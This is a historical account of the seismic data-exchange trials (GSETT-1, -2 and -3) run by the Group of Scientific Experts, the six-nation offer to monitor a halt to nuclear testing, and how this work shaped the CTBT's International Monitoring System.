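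Other measurements had no common definition. The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts found no agreed way to calculate complexity, one of the measurements Israelson had used at Hagfors, and could only ask each station to describe its own method. A centre could not safely compare complexity values from two stations that had calculated them differently. The Group wanted all stations to record digitally in a standard way, but in 1984 many still produced paper or film records, and standardisation was slow. Reading so many signals by hand also took a lot of work. Computers could do some of it, but they sometimes reported noise as a signal, and nobody yet knew how many false reports they would generate.

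Messages could also arrive too late to be useful. An automated WMO hub could pass on seismic data within a few minutes, but staff at some hubs relayed messages by hand, and the WMO could not estimate how long this would take. It expected the worst delays in parts of Africa and South America, in Afghanistan and Iran, and in New Zealand and Indonesia. Several of these places were in the regions with the fewest good stations, so if a single message arrived after the centre had finished its bulletin, the event might be poorly located or missing. The WMO advised that the service would improve significantly only if seismologists used it more regularly, but some countries had trouble organising regular use.

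No technical improvement could force a government to send its data. According to the *Nature* editorial, even seismologists' informal exchanges of data stopped on days when the Soviet Union tested underground. In a system with numbered messages and compulsory reports of breakdowns, such a gap would at least be easy to notice. It would be harder to notice if a country left one signal out of its usual bulletin, especially one too weak for foreign stations to record.

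Regular exchange of waveforms made this kind of omission harder. Under the 1978 rule, a government that asked for a record revealed which event it suspected, and then had to wait for an answer from the country it was asking about. If a station sends its waveforms routinely, other countries may have the record before anyone becomes suspicious. But if it sends only short sections around the signals its own staff detected, those staff still decide what other countries can see.

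## The three global trials and their results

The Group tested its design on a global scale three times, in 1984 (GSETT-1), in 1991 (GSETT-2) and from 1995 to 2000 (GSETT-3). GSETT stands for "Group of Scientific Experts' Technical Test". A few institutions at a time also ran many smaller tests, and the Group adopted new technology as it became available (Dahlman, 2013, *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*).

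The seismologists in the global trials worked mainly with natural earthquakes. They wanted to find out whether observatories in dozens of countries could report the same event, and whether a data centre could turn the reports into a reliable list of events within a few days. Earthquakes are as useful as explosions for testing this, but they cannot show how well anyone could have told the two apart.

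| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale operation | Late 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| Countries | 36 or 37 | 34 | 60, or "over 50" |
| Stations | 75 or 76 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary |
| Main data | Measurements | Measurements and short waveforms | Continuous waveforms, with more on request |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | Arlington, Virginia |

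Some entries have two values because the sources disagree. For the first trial, Dahlman gave 36 countries and 76 stations in 1986, but 37 countries and 75 stations in his 2013 article. For the third, he counts 60 countries and Console counts "over 50". Console writes that "up to four" centres analysed the data from the first two trials, whereas Dahlman lists the fourth, Canberra, only for the second. Some accounts place the American centre in Washington and others in Arlington, just across the Potomac River.

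### Measurements by telegram, 1984

The Group wanted to use the first trial to test its system for exchanging Level I data, the short lists of measurements, over the weather lines of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). In 1984 the Conference on Disarmament considered a recommendation that the experts meet from 30 July to 10 August to finish the instructions. The trial took place late that year.

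Stations on every continent contributed data. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-First Plenary Meeting* (1986), Dahlman told the delegates that participants had sent more than 150,000 measurements in almost 5,000 messages over the WMO network. That is about 2,000 measurements per station. Staff at the experimental data centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed the measurements.

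The Group agreed that the trial had "proved very successful". Most of the procedures for collecting, exchanging and analysing the measurements had worked satisfactorily, though some needed further development. The Group was more guarded about the weather lines, saying they could generally carry Level I data without distortion "in many parts of the world".

Dahlman's totals measure the volume of traffic, but not how many events the centres located correctly or how small an explosion they could have detected. The centres had to work mainly from numbers that others had read off seismograms. If an analyst in another country had misread an arrival, the staff in Stockholm could not check it without asking for the waveform.

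The experts took more than a year to agree on a description of the results. In March 1986, experts and representatives from 24 countries met more often, Dahlman thought, than at any earlier session. They settled on a provisional summary of eight pages but could not finish the detailed report, partly because they had to shorten it. They submitted the full report and a revised summary that summer, according to a list of documents from the Conference on Disarmament (1986).

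Dahlman presented the provisional summary on 27 March 1986, five days after an American nuclear test in Nevada. Just before he spoke, the conference had again failed to set up a committee on a test ban. The neutral and non-aligned members had proposed a mandate for the committee and the socialist states supported them, but Australia, speaking for a group of Western countries, said there was no consensus. The seismologists had shown that a data exchange was feasible, but governments were not yet negotiating the test ban treaty that would require it.

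### Waveforms, 1991

Developments after the first trial made a more ambitious one possible. In June 1985, NORSAR held a workshop for the Geneva disarmament conference to demonstrate the new NORESS array, and 84 people from 41 countries came. Ringdal and colleagues say that the workshop renewed the Group's inspiration, and that NORESS became the model for small arrays in other countries. In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed an exchange of waveforms, and the Group decided in 1987 to try one.

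The Conference on Disarmament (1991) published the preliminary results that August, in a summary by the leaders of the Group's five study groups. The trial had four phases. The participants first set up their equipment and procedures, then ran short tests, including a rehearsal in November and December 1990 (misprinted as 1991 in the summary). The full-scale operation followed, and then the evaluation. Peter Basham of Canada coordinated the work.

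In the full-scale phase, 60 stations in 34 countries supplied data for 42 consecutive days. The operation lasted 49 days, presumably because the last bulletins were due seven days after the data. There were fewer stations than in 1984, but they sent much more data. Most recorded digitally and could supply waveforms along with their measurements. A few still used analogue recorders and could send only measurements, but they helped fill gaps in geographic coverage.

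Each participating country had a national data centre, and together more than 100 people worked in them. Many centres used computers that detected signals automatically and displayed the records for analysts to measure on screen. The analysts then cut out the section of waveform around each signal and sent it with the measurements. Some countries had a neighbour or partner take the measurements for them or run their whole national centre. Others could report only a little because they were short of money or their stations were often out of operation.

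The national centres sent about 500 megabytes of data in more than 20,000 messages over 42 days. That is about 12 megabytes a day, almost four times the 3.1 megabytes that Console gives for 1991. The centres used whatever connections were available, including public data networks and direct dial-up links between computers, which worked very well. The WMO's lines were adequate for measurements but had difficulty carrying waveforms and long bulletins. Several countries still had no other way to send data.

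For the first time, the Group also tried sending seismic data through Inmarsat, the satellite system for ships. Its portable ground stations could serve remote regions that other networks did not reach. Inmarsat's representative told the experts that they could start using it at once, subject to the rules of the countries where they placed the ground stations.

### More signals than the centres could explain

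The four data centres received about 65,000 detected signals, or roughly 1,550 a day, and more than 80,000 sections of waveform from 47 of the stations. The daily volume was twice that of the earlier tests for GSETT-2, partly because many countries reported more signals from nearby sources.

The centres found no matching event for more than half of the signals. About half of the stations were in and around Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts and rock bursts (sudden failures of rock in mines) of magnitude 1 to 4. Often only one station recorded a signal, so the centres had nothing to match it with. Africa and South America still had few stations, although several countries there had joined since the rehearsals. The smallest event the network could detect therefore varied greatly from region to region.

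About 13,000 signals, or one in five, arrived after the deadline. Fewer than 2 per cent of the messages contained formatting errors, but the centres received more than 3,000 duplicates, which took up several hundred megabytes. According to the summary, the links between the centres caused the duplicates, and minor changes were expected to fix them.

Most national centres received all the final bulletins, but usually a day or two late, and in a few cases at least fifteen days late. The Group had never before tried requesting additional waveforms on this scale. Some centres answered most requests in time, but others had software problems, too few staff, or no program that could handle requests automatically.

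When analysts at the data centres examined the waveforms they had requested, they found several hundred clear signals that nobody had reported. The waveforms also considerably improved the lists of events, especially the estimates of depth, though the Group wanted to study the improvement further before quantifying it.

The trial also gave the Group guidance on where to put stations. Those on islands and coasts, where the sea shakes the ground, generally contributed far less than sensitive stations inside continents. The trial included 12 arrays and 48 single stations. The arrays were important for finding weak events at any distance and for a first estimate of their location, and the modern single stations were also valuable.

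### Four lists of events

Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each compiled a list of events and exchanged provisional versions every day to reconcile them. High-speed satellite, fibre-optic and land lines connected the centres with a communications hub in Washington and a node in Stockholm. Technicians did not install the satellite link between Moscow and Washington until 29 April, a week into the trial, but the network ran very well after that.

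Although the links worked well, the four centres' event lists often disagreed. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins appeared in all four lists, and about 60 per cent appeared in at least three. The other 40 per cent appeared in only one or two. The convenors noted that the results should have been essentially identical and left the explanation to the later evaluation.

Late data may account for part of the difference. Suppose only three stations record a small earthquake, and a centre needs all three arrival times to locate it. If one in five signals, at random, is late, all three will be on time in only about half of such cases (0.8³ = 0.51). A message that travels to Stockholm and Moscow by different routes may reach Stockholm before the deadline and Moscow after it. Stockholm would then list the earthquake, while Moscow would have two unexplained signals.

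Analysts could also make different choices from the same data. With hundreds of unmatched signals a day, a few were bound to fit together by chance. Two centres might combine different signals, and each combination could look like a small event. Even the larger earthquakes in the final bulletins did not line up neatly along the boundaries between the Earth's plates, where most earthquakes happen. The summary concluded that seismologists would have to review the bulletins, without daily deadlines, to judge the network's performance properly. They planned to compare the results with the lists of established agencies such as the National Earthquake Information Center in the United States.

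These results mattered for a treaty because a government might have to act on an event that appeared in one list but not another. If Washington had listed a small event at a Soviet test site and Moscow had not, the Soviet government could have called the listing a mistake, and the trial's results would have made that plausible. An evader would also keep a secret test small, and few stations tend to record small events.

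The Group had not yet tried to tell earthquakes from explosions with the shared data, a subject the convenors called "of crucial importance" for states monitoring a test ban. The records from the trial provided the first common basis for studying this problem. After 15 years, the Group could exchange waveforms among more than 30 countries, but it had no agreed measure of how well the waveforms would reveal a nuclear explosion.

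### From four centres to one

After the second trial the Group gave up the idea of several linked centres and decided to have one, in the United States. It also divided the stations into about 50 primary stations, which would transmit their records continuously, and about 100 auxiliary stations, which would send data on request. Dahlman attributes both changes to the results of the trial and to rapid progress in computers and communications. He does not give the argument in detail, but most of it follows from the preliminary results.

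Each of the four centres had to sort the same large number of signals, and some did not have enough staff to answer requests. The centres then had to compare their lists, and there were still many events that not all of them had found. A single centre could put its experts and money into one set of computers, apply one set of rules, and publish one bulletin.

The main argument for several centres had been that neither superpower would have to trust the other's analysts. The Soviet Union no longer existed by the time the third trial began, so this probably mattered less. Better communications also offered a different safeguard, because the centre could pass on the waveforms as well as its conclusions, and any government with competent seismologists could then repeat the analysis.

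With a single centre instead of four, any error in the software or travel-time tables would also affect every bulletin, and there would be no conflicting list that might expose it. The Group was removing the disagreements between centres but relying on national analysts to notice such errors.

### Continuous data, and data on request

In the second trial, the staff of the national centres decided which signals to report and which pieces of waveform to extract. They could easily miss a signal without meaning to hide it, and the data centres later found several hundred unreported signals in requested records. With continuous data from the primary stations, analysts at the international centre could search the whole record themselves, using the same method for every country. They would also see at once if a station stopped transmitting.

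Continuous transmission requires far more capacity. An instrument that takes 20 readings a second, at two bytes each, produces about 3.5 megabytes a day. An array of 25 such instruments would produce 86 megabytes, seven times what all the national centres together sent on an average day in 1991. Few countries could have afforded to transmit continuously from every station they owned, and many stations would have done little to help detect new events.

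Auxiliary stations solve this problem by transmitting only the data the centre requests. The computer first finds an event from the primary stations and calculates a rough location. It then estimates when the waves reached a nearby auxiliary station and requests a few minutes of its record. The additional arrival times make the location more precise, and a station closer to the event may improve the estimate of its depth. An auxiliary station that sends ten minutes of data for each of five events a day transmits only 3.5 per cent of its full record.

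If a region lacks primary stations, the centre may miss a small event there and so have no reason to request data from the auxiliary stations. Where only auxiliary stations are missing, the centre may detect the event but locate it poorly.

### Arlington, 1995 to 2000

The seismologists planned the third trial at meetings that included a workshop in Erice, Sicily, in November 1993. Svein Mykkeltveit of NORSAR helped lead the planning. By then governments were preparing to negotiate the treaty, and in March 1994 the Group gave their negotiating committee a paper on the trial, the UN's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994). For the first time, the Group was testing a system while diplomats were deciding what the treaty would require.

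According to Console, the plan as of August 1994 was for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, which the Group called alpha and beta stations. National data centres would supply a third kind of information, called gamma data. Dahlman reports that 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations took part. The auxiliary network was nearly complete, but the primary network was about a quarter smaller than planned, probably because a primary station needs a reliable, continuous link, which is harder to provide than an occasional connection. The total of 133 stations was still more than twice that of 1991.

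The prototype international data centre in Arlington operated continuously from January 1995. Its computers collected data as the stations recorded them, detected the signals, and worked out which ones came from the same event. They calculated each event's location, depth and magnitude, and other measurements that would help screen out earthquakes.

The centre published the results in two forms. Computers produced automatic lists of events, which were available sooner but could include false matches. Analysts then examined the signals on screen, corrected the lists and issued a reviewed bulletin every day. They worked to the deadlines that would apply once the treaty was in force, so the centre could not put off difficult cases, which the seismologists had wanted to do after the 1991 trial.

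By the time the centre closed, the reviewed bulletins contained 99,212 events, or about 53 a day. Going by the National Research Council's count of the world's seismic events, that is about as many as occur above magnitude 3.6. The bulletins must have included smaller events from well-covered regions and missed some larger ones elsewhere. The total shows that the analysts could keep up with the work for five years, but not how many events they missed or how many entries were wrong.

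Console says that two established earthquake agencies, the US National Earthquake Information Center and the International Seismological Centre, used the bulletins to markedly improve their own lists. This is useful outside evidence of the bulletins' quality, although Console, who reports it, was a member of the Group. He also reports that participation grew steadily and that engineers added new functions every few months. The centre began with seismic data alone and eventually received data from more than 200 facilities, including stations that monitored radioactive material and sound in the ocean and the air. It continued to operate while the treaty's permanent centre in Vienna was being set up. Console dates its closure to February 2000 and Dahlman to March.

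### Stockholm without a data centre

In the first two trials, the Swedish centre in Stockholm gave the Group a list of events from a country outside both alliances. In 1991 the Swedes also ran a communications node that helped to connect the centres. A delegate who trusted neither the American nor the Soviet list could compare them with the Swedish one. But the 1991 results made this comparison less useful, because the centres often disagreed for ordinary reasons. If an event was missing from the Swedish list, that would not have proved that Washington or Moscow had invented it.

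In the third trial Sweden no longer compiled a global list. Dahlman still chaired the Group, but the daily analysis took place at a centre in Arlington, so the United States gained control over the premises and much of the equipment on which everyone else relied. Seismologists and engineers from many countries came to Arlington under a visiting scientist programme and helped to develop, run and evaluate the centre. Many of those who trained there later worked for the treaty's organisation.

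The centre also distributed its data and bulletins to institutions around the world, so a government that doubted the American centre's list could still check it. But that government now had to match the signals and locate the events itself, with its own computers and seismologists.

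## Contributions from Finland, Austria, Switzerland, India and the six-nation initiative

Finland had seismologists who could do such work. In 1976, the year of the Group's first session, the Institute of Seismology at the University of Helsinki began a research programme on verifying nuclear tests, funded by the foreign ministry. According to *Seismology in Finland in the Twentieth Century* (Luosto and Hyvönen, 2001), Heikki Korhonen, who directed the institute from 1977 to 1991, gave the Group's work a high priority. The institute was small. Around 2000 it had 11 academic and 15 technical posts, and its staff also studied Finland's own earthquakes and lectured at the university.

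Finnish seismologists had followed nuclear tests since before the Group existed. The Soviet test site on Novaya Zemlya is only about 1,800 kilometres from southern Finland, and the huge explosions there helped stimulate Finnish seismology around 1960. A group of young physicists under Matti Nurmia built sensitive seismographs that recorded some of these tests. Their colleagues worked out how to estimate the size of Soviet atmospheric explosions using seismographs and microbarographs, which record small changes in air pressure.

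### The array at Sysmä

In 1985 the institute completed an experimental seismic array at Sysmä, in southern Finland, in cooperation with NORSAR. It was first called FINESA, then FINESS after an upgrade in 1993, and is now called FINES. The upgraded array has 16 seismometers, one at the centre and 15 around it, within a circle two kilometres across. Its ideal gain is therefore √16, or 4, which equals 0.6 magnitude units. The main Soviet site in Kazakhstan was about 3,400 kilometres away, a good distance for recording P-waves.

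Finland ran the array, but the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, donated the instruments for the 1993 upgrade. The University of Helsinki paid for the buildings and the local telephone network. The United States had also equipped two Finnish stations in 1962 and 1963 as part of a worldwide network. A suspicious government might have doubted that stations with American equipment were independent. However, the array sent its data continuously to both Helsinki and NORSAR, so a record altered in Helsinki would not have matched the Norwegian copy.

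FINES later became a primary station of the treaty's monitoring system and was one of the first to be certified, according to the University of Helsinki's *Nuclear test monitoring*. The station sends its data to Vienna by satellite.

Finland's diplomacy was less ambitious than Sweden's. *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region* (Brodén, Jonter and colleagues, 2025) describes the Finnish approach as pragmatic, gradual and attentive to the positions of the nuclear powers. Supplying seismologists and an array suited this policy because Finland could do so without telling either superpower to stop testing. Finland and Sweden have since joined NATO, but their arrays remain part of the monitoring system.

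### India's array and India's explosions

In October 1958, two months after the Conference of Experts ended, an Indian journal published *Seismic Recording in India of Nuclear Test Explosions*. India has had a seismic array near Gauribidanur, in the south of the country, since 1965. It is about 4,000 kilometres from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, roughly as far as Hagfors is. Seismologists can locate an earthquake from this array alone. *The role of seismic arrays in continuous monitoring of seismicity* summarises what they learned about earthquakes up to about 400 kilometres away. The array was therefore useful to Indian science whether or not governments agreed on a test ban, as Myrdal had hoped existing stations would be.

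Indian researchers also worked on detecting explosions in the air. Varghese and Kumar (1970), in *Detection and location of an atmospheric nuclear explosion by microbarograph arrays*, explained that sensitive microbarographs can detect the pressure waves from such an explosion, but that eddies in the wind produce similar disturbances. India took part in the SIPRI study of 1968, and in 1986 its government and five others promised to take an active part in the Group.

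By then India had carried out its own nuclear explosion, firing a device of about 12 kilotons on 18 May 1974. India described the explosion as peaceful, while Schmalberger writes that it was "allegedly for peaceful purposes". Under the yield relations for Nevada and eastern Kazakhstan, an explosion of that size would have a magnitude of 4.9 to 5.3, above the British experts' threshold of about 4.5 for identifying events. The dispute was over what India meant to do with the technology, which seismology could not determine and which was outside the Group's mandate.

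India refused to sign the test-ban treaty in 1996, objecting that it let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals. In May 1998 it announced five more tests within a few days. The treaty's monitoring stations did not detect the last two, both below one kiloton, and Physics World's *India tests nuclear bombs* cites experts who thought no network could have detected them. Foreign seismologists might not have known about these two tests without India's announcement, and without signals they could not check whether the explosions were as large as India claimed.

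### Geneva and Vienna

Switzerland and Austria are more important in this history as hosts than as sources of data. The Group met in Geneva, and Article II of the treaty, as reproduced by Nuke Watch, gave the treaty's organisation a permanent seat in Vienna. A neutral city was convenient for delegations from both alliances, but hosting gave neither country control over the measurements. The same article makes every party to the treaty a member of the organisation, so Austria belongs to it on the same terms as the others.

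### An offer to monitor a halt in testing

In 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania began a joint campaign against the nuclear arms race. Olof Palme, the Swedish prime minister, started it with the support of Indira Gandhi in India. The leaders held their first conference in New Delhi in January 1985, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Group Will Urge End of Nuclear Arms Race*. Sweden was neutral and Greece was a member of NATO, although journalists often called all six countries non-aligned.

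On 24 October 1985, a month before Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva, the six leaders asked both men to suspend nuclear tests for 12 months. In their message, which appears in the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 October 1985 from the representatives of Argentina, Greece, India* (1985), they said that verification was difficult but not impossible. They offered "third-party verification", with monitoring equipment in their own countries.

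The offer had some substance because some of the six countries were close enough to the test sites for stations there to detect tests of ordinary size. Mexico City is about 2,500 kilometres from the Nevada test site, and Sweden and India already had seismic arrays some 4,000 kilometres from the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Sceptics in Washington, however, worried about very small or muffled tests.

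Gorbachev had begun a moratorium on Soviet tests that August. On 5 December he wrote to Reagan to suggest that they accept the six countries' offer. He was also willing to let American inspectors visit Soviet test sites to resolve any remaining doubts, provided the United States also stopped testing. This was a large concession, because the Soviet Union had long resisted inspection.

The White House welcomed the idea of inspections, but its spokesman, Larry Speakes, said that verification should not depend on a halt to testing and that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and safe. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*, another official said of the monitoring stations in the six countries, "It would be good only if it's comprehensive enough to do the job." He also complained that the Soviets had not said what equipment they would accept there.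 Others in the administration considered the whole proposal propaganda, since the Soviet Union had finished a round of tests just before it stopped testing.

The United States and the Soviet Union continued to answer the six leaders differently. In March 1986 Gorbachev promised them that the Soviet Union would not test until the United States did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. The United States tested nine days later, but the Soviet Union did not resume testing.

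In an announcement of 14 March, Reagan mentioned his correspondence with the six but not their offer to monitor a halt (Reagan Library, 1986). He proposed talks with the Soviet Union alone, on better ways to verify the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 and a companion treaty on peaceful explosions. He also invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to examine CORRTEX, an American method that measures how the shock wave from an explosion spreads through the ground. CORRTEX is designed to measure the yield of a test that both sides know about, so it could have helped enforce a limit on the size of tests but could not have detected a secret test during a halt.

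### The plan from Ixtapa

The six leaders met again in Ixtapa, Mexico, in August 1986, with Ingvar Carlsson representing Sweden after Palme's assassination in February. This time they published a detailed technical plan, which is attached to the United Nations' *Lettre datée du 14 août 1986, adressée au Secrétaire général* (1986).

The six countries proposed temporary stations at the three test sites that the superpowers had recently used: Nevada, the Kazakh site and Novaya Zemlya. Five to eight linked portable stations would surround each site, for a total of 15 to 24. The six countries would help to set them up and run them for an initial year, and would share all the data with both superpowers. According to the plan, instruments this close could detect explosions of a few kilotons or even a few tons. They would also record small earthquakes, so the six countries offered to help inspect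 the site of any event that could be mistaken for a test.

To detect tests elsewhere in each country, observers from the six nations would work at 20 to 30 existing seismic stations in the United States and as many in the Soviet Union. They would check that the staff used the instruments properly and reported all the data. The West had distrusted national stations since 1958, and these checks addressed that concern. Regions with large underground cavities or loose rock, where a test would produce weaker signals, might need special arrangements.

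Large chemical explosions, such as those in mining, could also cause false alarms. The six countries offered to work out and take part in inspections for these as well.

The six could take some of the measures without the superpowers' consent. They would quickly exchange data about suspected tests, consult each other informally on doubtful events and publish joint annual statistics, much as FOA already did for Sweden. They would also support the Group. For the other measures, they asked for a meeting between their experts and those of the superpowers.

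The plan included no cost estimate. It suggested that the participants might analyse the data together, but included no procedure for settling disagreements. It also covered only American and Soviet territory. India would have sent observers to the superpowers' stations, but nobody would have monitored the site of its own 1974 nuclear test.

### Why the offer failed

Eleven days after the leaders signed their declaration, Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium to 1 January 1987. FBIS (1986), the American government service that analysed foreign broadcasts, noted that he cited the six leaders' appeals to support his decision. The appeals were useful to him because they showed that governments outside the Soviet bloc also wanted a halt to testing. But he could not carry out the monitoring plan without the United States.

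American officials raised doubts about verification, but they also had a reason to continue testing that even perfect monitoring would not have removed. In a statement of 29 March 1986, the administration said it needed a moderate level of testing for as long as nuclear weapons were necessary for deterrence (Reagan Library, 1986). Schmalberger observed that arguments over verification could hide a lack of political will to conclude a treaty, but in this case the administration was fairly open about wanting to continue testing.

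The superpowers were also beginning to deal with each other directly. By the time the six leaders met in Ixtapa, American scientists had set up stations around the Kazakh test site under a private agreement with their Soviet colleagues. If Soviet officials would admit Americans, the United States had less need for Mexicans or Swedes to monitor the site for it. American officials might also have doubted the impartiality of observers whose leaders were publicly campaigning for a test ban, though the recorded American objections were to the testing halt itself and the adequacy of the monitoring.

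The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, so there was no longer a halt for the six countries to monitor. That November the American and Soviet governments opened negotiations on verification and soon agreed to measure one or two explosions at each other's test sites, with yields of 100 to 150 kilotons. The agreement, described in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, allowed each side to use CORRTEX or seismic measurements.

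### Two ways to involve third parties

The Group could work while the superpowers continued testing, but the six leaders were asking first for a political decision to stop, and most of their plan depended on it.

If the superpowers had agreed, however, the six countries would have gained access that the Group never had. Observers at the stations could have checked the instruments themselves instead of relying on reports from national staff. The temporary stations around the test sites would also have recorded much smaller explosions there than a sparse global network could. But nobody had tried the arrangement, whereas the Group had already completed its first global trial.

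The two efforts came together in Geneva that August. Argentina, India, Mexico and Sweden, the four of the six nations in the disarmament conference, submitted the Ixtapa plan as document CD/723, listed as the United Nations' *Letter dated 86/08/13 addressed to the President of the Conference on Disarmament* (1986). The next document, CD/724, was the Soviet proposal to exchange waveforms, which the Group took up. The six leaders were still issuing joint declarations in June 1989.

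## How the trials became the treaty's monitoring system

The Soviet Union proposed an exchange of waveforms in 1986, and ten years later it was part of a finished treaty. The Geneva disarmament conference negotiated the CTBT from January 1994 to August 1996, after Russia, France and the United States had suspended their tests. Johnson (2009), who followed the talks from Geneva as a reporter and test-ban campaigner, describes the design of the International Monitoring System (IMS) in *Unfinished Business* as their most genuinely multilateral part. She partly credits the Group's years of preparation.

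### How the Group's work reached the negotiators

The Group's reports gave the negotiators a design to start from, and from January 1995 they could see it put into practice in the third trial. According to Ringdal and colleagues, the negotiators drew heavily on the expertise of the Group's national delegations as well as on its results. Norway's foreign ministry had also published an expert study in May 1992, after a question in parliament about the last Soviet test at Novaya Zemlya.

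Peter Marshall, a British seismologist from Blacknest, was the main link. He had belonged to the Group since 1976 and had advised the British delegation in the three-power test-ban talks of 1977 to 1980. In 1994 the negotiators put him in charge of the non-seismic technologies, while Ajit Kumar of India oversaw the seismic network in close contact with the Group. Marshall later coordinated the technical design of the whole system. From 1995 Patrick Cole of Australia negotiated the treaty language for the system, and Ralph Alewine of the United States coordinated the work on the data centre.

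Johnson credits Marshall with explaining the political consequences and cost of each technical option, so that delegations with few experts could understand what they were choosing. The Group's mandate had kept it from addressing such questions, but Marshall could do so as a coordinator for the negotiators.

Sweden contributed complete treaty texts as well as seismologists. It submitted its first draft, which Thorsson had announced, in March 1977, and new versions in 1983, in 1991 and twice in 1993. The later drafts put the technical details in protocols attached to the treaty, where Sweden could update them as the Group's design changed. The 1996 treaty is structured similarly, with articles that set out the monitoring system's purpose and a protocol that lists the stations.

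But the negotiators departed from Sweden's 1993 drafts, which would have given verification to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear plants. The conference created a separate organisation instead. In 1996 Iran and Australia submitted competing drafts, and the final version came from the chairman of the negotiating committee, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands. Sweden's ambassador, Lars Norberg, had chaired the working group on verification in 1995.

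### From one technology to four

The negotiators had to go beyond the Group's seismology to cover the air and the ocean as well. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who chaired the working group in 1994, asked every delegation to state in writing what it wanted to verify, which methods it wanted to use and what it meant by "cost effective". The experts then compared seven technologies and worked out six possible networks. Four were for detecting explosions of one kiloton, one was for five kilotons and one was for 100 tons.

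The negotiators chose a yield of one kiloton as the basis for calculating how many stations the system needed. Some delegations feared that the nuclear powers would take this as permission for smaller tests. Marshall explained that the figure was only for this calculation, and that the network would probably detect many smaller explosions too. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size.

Seismic stations remained the core of the system, and the negotiators added three other networks:

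- **Hydroacoustic stations** detect sound waves in the ocean.
- **Infrasound stations** record very low-frequency sound from explosions in the air.
- **Radionuclide stations** collect radioactive particles, and some also measure gases that can leak out of the ground after an underground test.

The radionuclide network filled a gap in the Group's design, because seismic waves cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. The experts wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion within 14 days. China doubted that the gas sensors were worth their cost, and wanted the system to include satellites but not infrasound. Russia suggested replacing some ground stations with three specially equipped aircraft, which would take off only after a suspicious event. The negotiators settled on 80 radionuclide stations on the ground, half with gas sensors, and left out the satellites.

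All three additions followed the pattern the Group had developed for seismology, in which permanent stations around the world send their data to one international centre.

| | The Group's 1978 design | Third trial | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | About 50 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary |
| Waveforms | On request | Continuous from primary stations, on request from auxiliary ones | As in the trial |
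| Data centres | More than one | One, in Arlington | One, in Vienna |
| Other technologies | None | Added during the trial | 11 hydroacoustic, 60 infrasound and 80 radionuclide stations |
| Who judges an event | Each government | Each government | Each member state |

The auxiliary network grew beyond the roughly 100 stations the Group had planned. Most of these stations already belonged to national agencies or universities, which were expected to pay all or part of the running costs.

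Politics also affected where the stations went. In January 1996, when the network seemed settled, Russia asked for four more seismic and radionuclide stations near the other nuclear powers' test sites, arguing that Novaya Zemlya was more closely watched than Nevada. Russian diplomats later explained that a ban on even the smallest explosions, which France and the United States had endorsed the previous year, required better coverage of the places where a state could most easily conduct such tests. China objected that its site at Lop Nor was already more closely monitored than the global average. American diplomats negotiated a compromise that moved one planned station from California to Nevada and another, in Kazakhstan, closer to the Chinese border.

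### Who analyses and who judges

The negotiators also disagreed about how much analysis the data centre should do. The United States, the only country that had run a prototype, wanted the centre to produce a list of detected events and leave all interpretation to governments. The non-aligned members of the conference feared that most countries would then have data they could not use. They wanted the centre to identify at least the clearly natural events.

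The treaty gives each side part of what it wanted. The centre locates and measures each event and screens out the clearly natural ones, but it does not declare any of the rest a nuclear explosion. All signatory states can obtain the raw data as well as the analysis, so they can check the centre's work and reach their own conclusions. This access is much wider than in the Group's 1978 design.

Ringdal and colleagues contrast this division of labour with the IAEA, whose secretariat assesses possible violations itself. The difference goes back to the Group's "purely scientific" mandate and, before that, to Moscow's conditions of 1966. The Group's three trials therefore tested how to collect and analyse signals but not how an international body might judge possible violations, so the negotiators had no tested method for doing that.

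There were other reasons to leave the judgement to states. An accusation of secret testing could have serious consequences, and the secretariat might have to accuse states that it depends on for money and station sites. Governments also have intelligence from satellites and other sources, which the treaty lets them use but which they may not want to share in full.

However, a government needs its own experts to use its right to judge. In 1999 the Norwegian parliament decided that Norway should act as if the treaty were already in force, and made NORSAR the national data centre. NORSAR has staff on duty around the clock and gives the foreign ministry more detailed assessments than the Vienna secretariat is allowed to provide. Many countries have nothing comparable, so the non-aligned states' concern of 1994 was evidently justified. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a programme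 to give every signatory the capacity to analyse the data, which helped to set up two new national centres in 2025.

States would also decide together whether to inspect the site of a suspicious event. China wanted inspections to be difficult to approve, and in a late compromise with the United States it secured a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must vote for one.

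### A veto that had little to do with seismology

India, whose representative had overseen the seismic work in 1994, blocked the treaty in August 1996. It wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament, and it objected to the clause on entry into force because the clause made India one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The Geneva conference works by consensus, so it could not forward the negotiating committee's report to the UN General Assembly.

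Belgium and Australia found a way around the veto. Near the end of the conference's meeting on 22 August, the Belgian ambassador asked for the treaty text to be issued as an official document, and the president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Australia then submitted the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. The clause on entry into force remained unchanged, although several diplomats had warned that it could keep the treaty from taking effect.

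### From Arlington to Vienna

The treaty requires a working verification system on the day it enters into force, so the signatories had to start building one beforehand. On 19 November 1996 they set up a Preparatory Commission, and its secretariat began work in Vienna on 17 March 1997. Both are usually called the CTBTO, after the permanent organisation they are meant to become.

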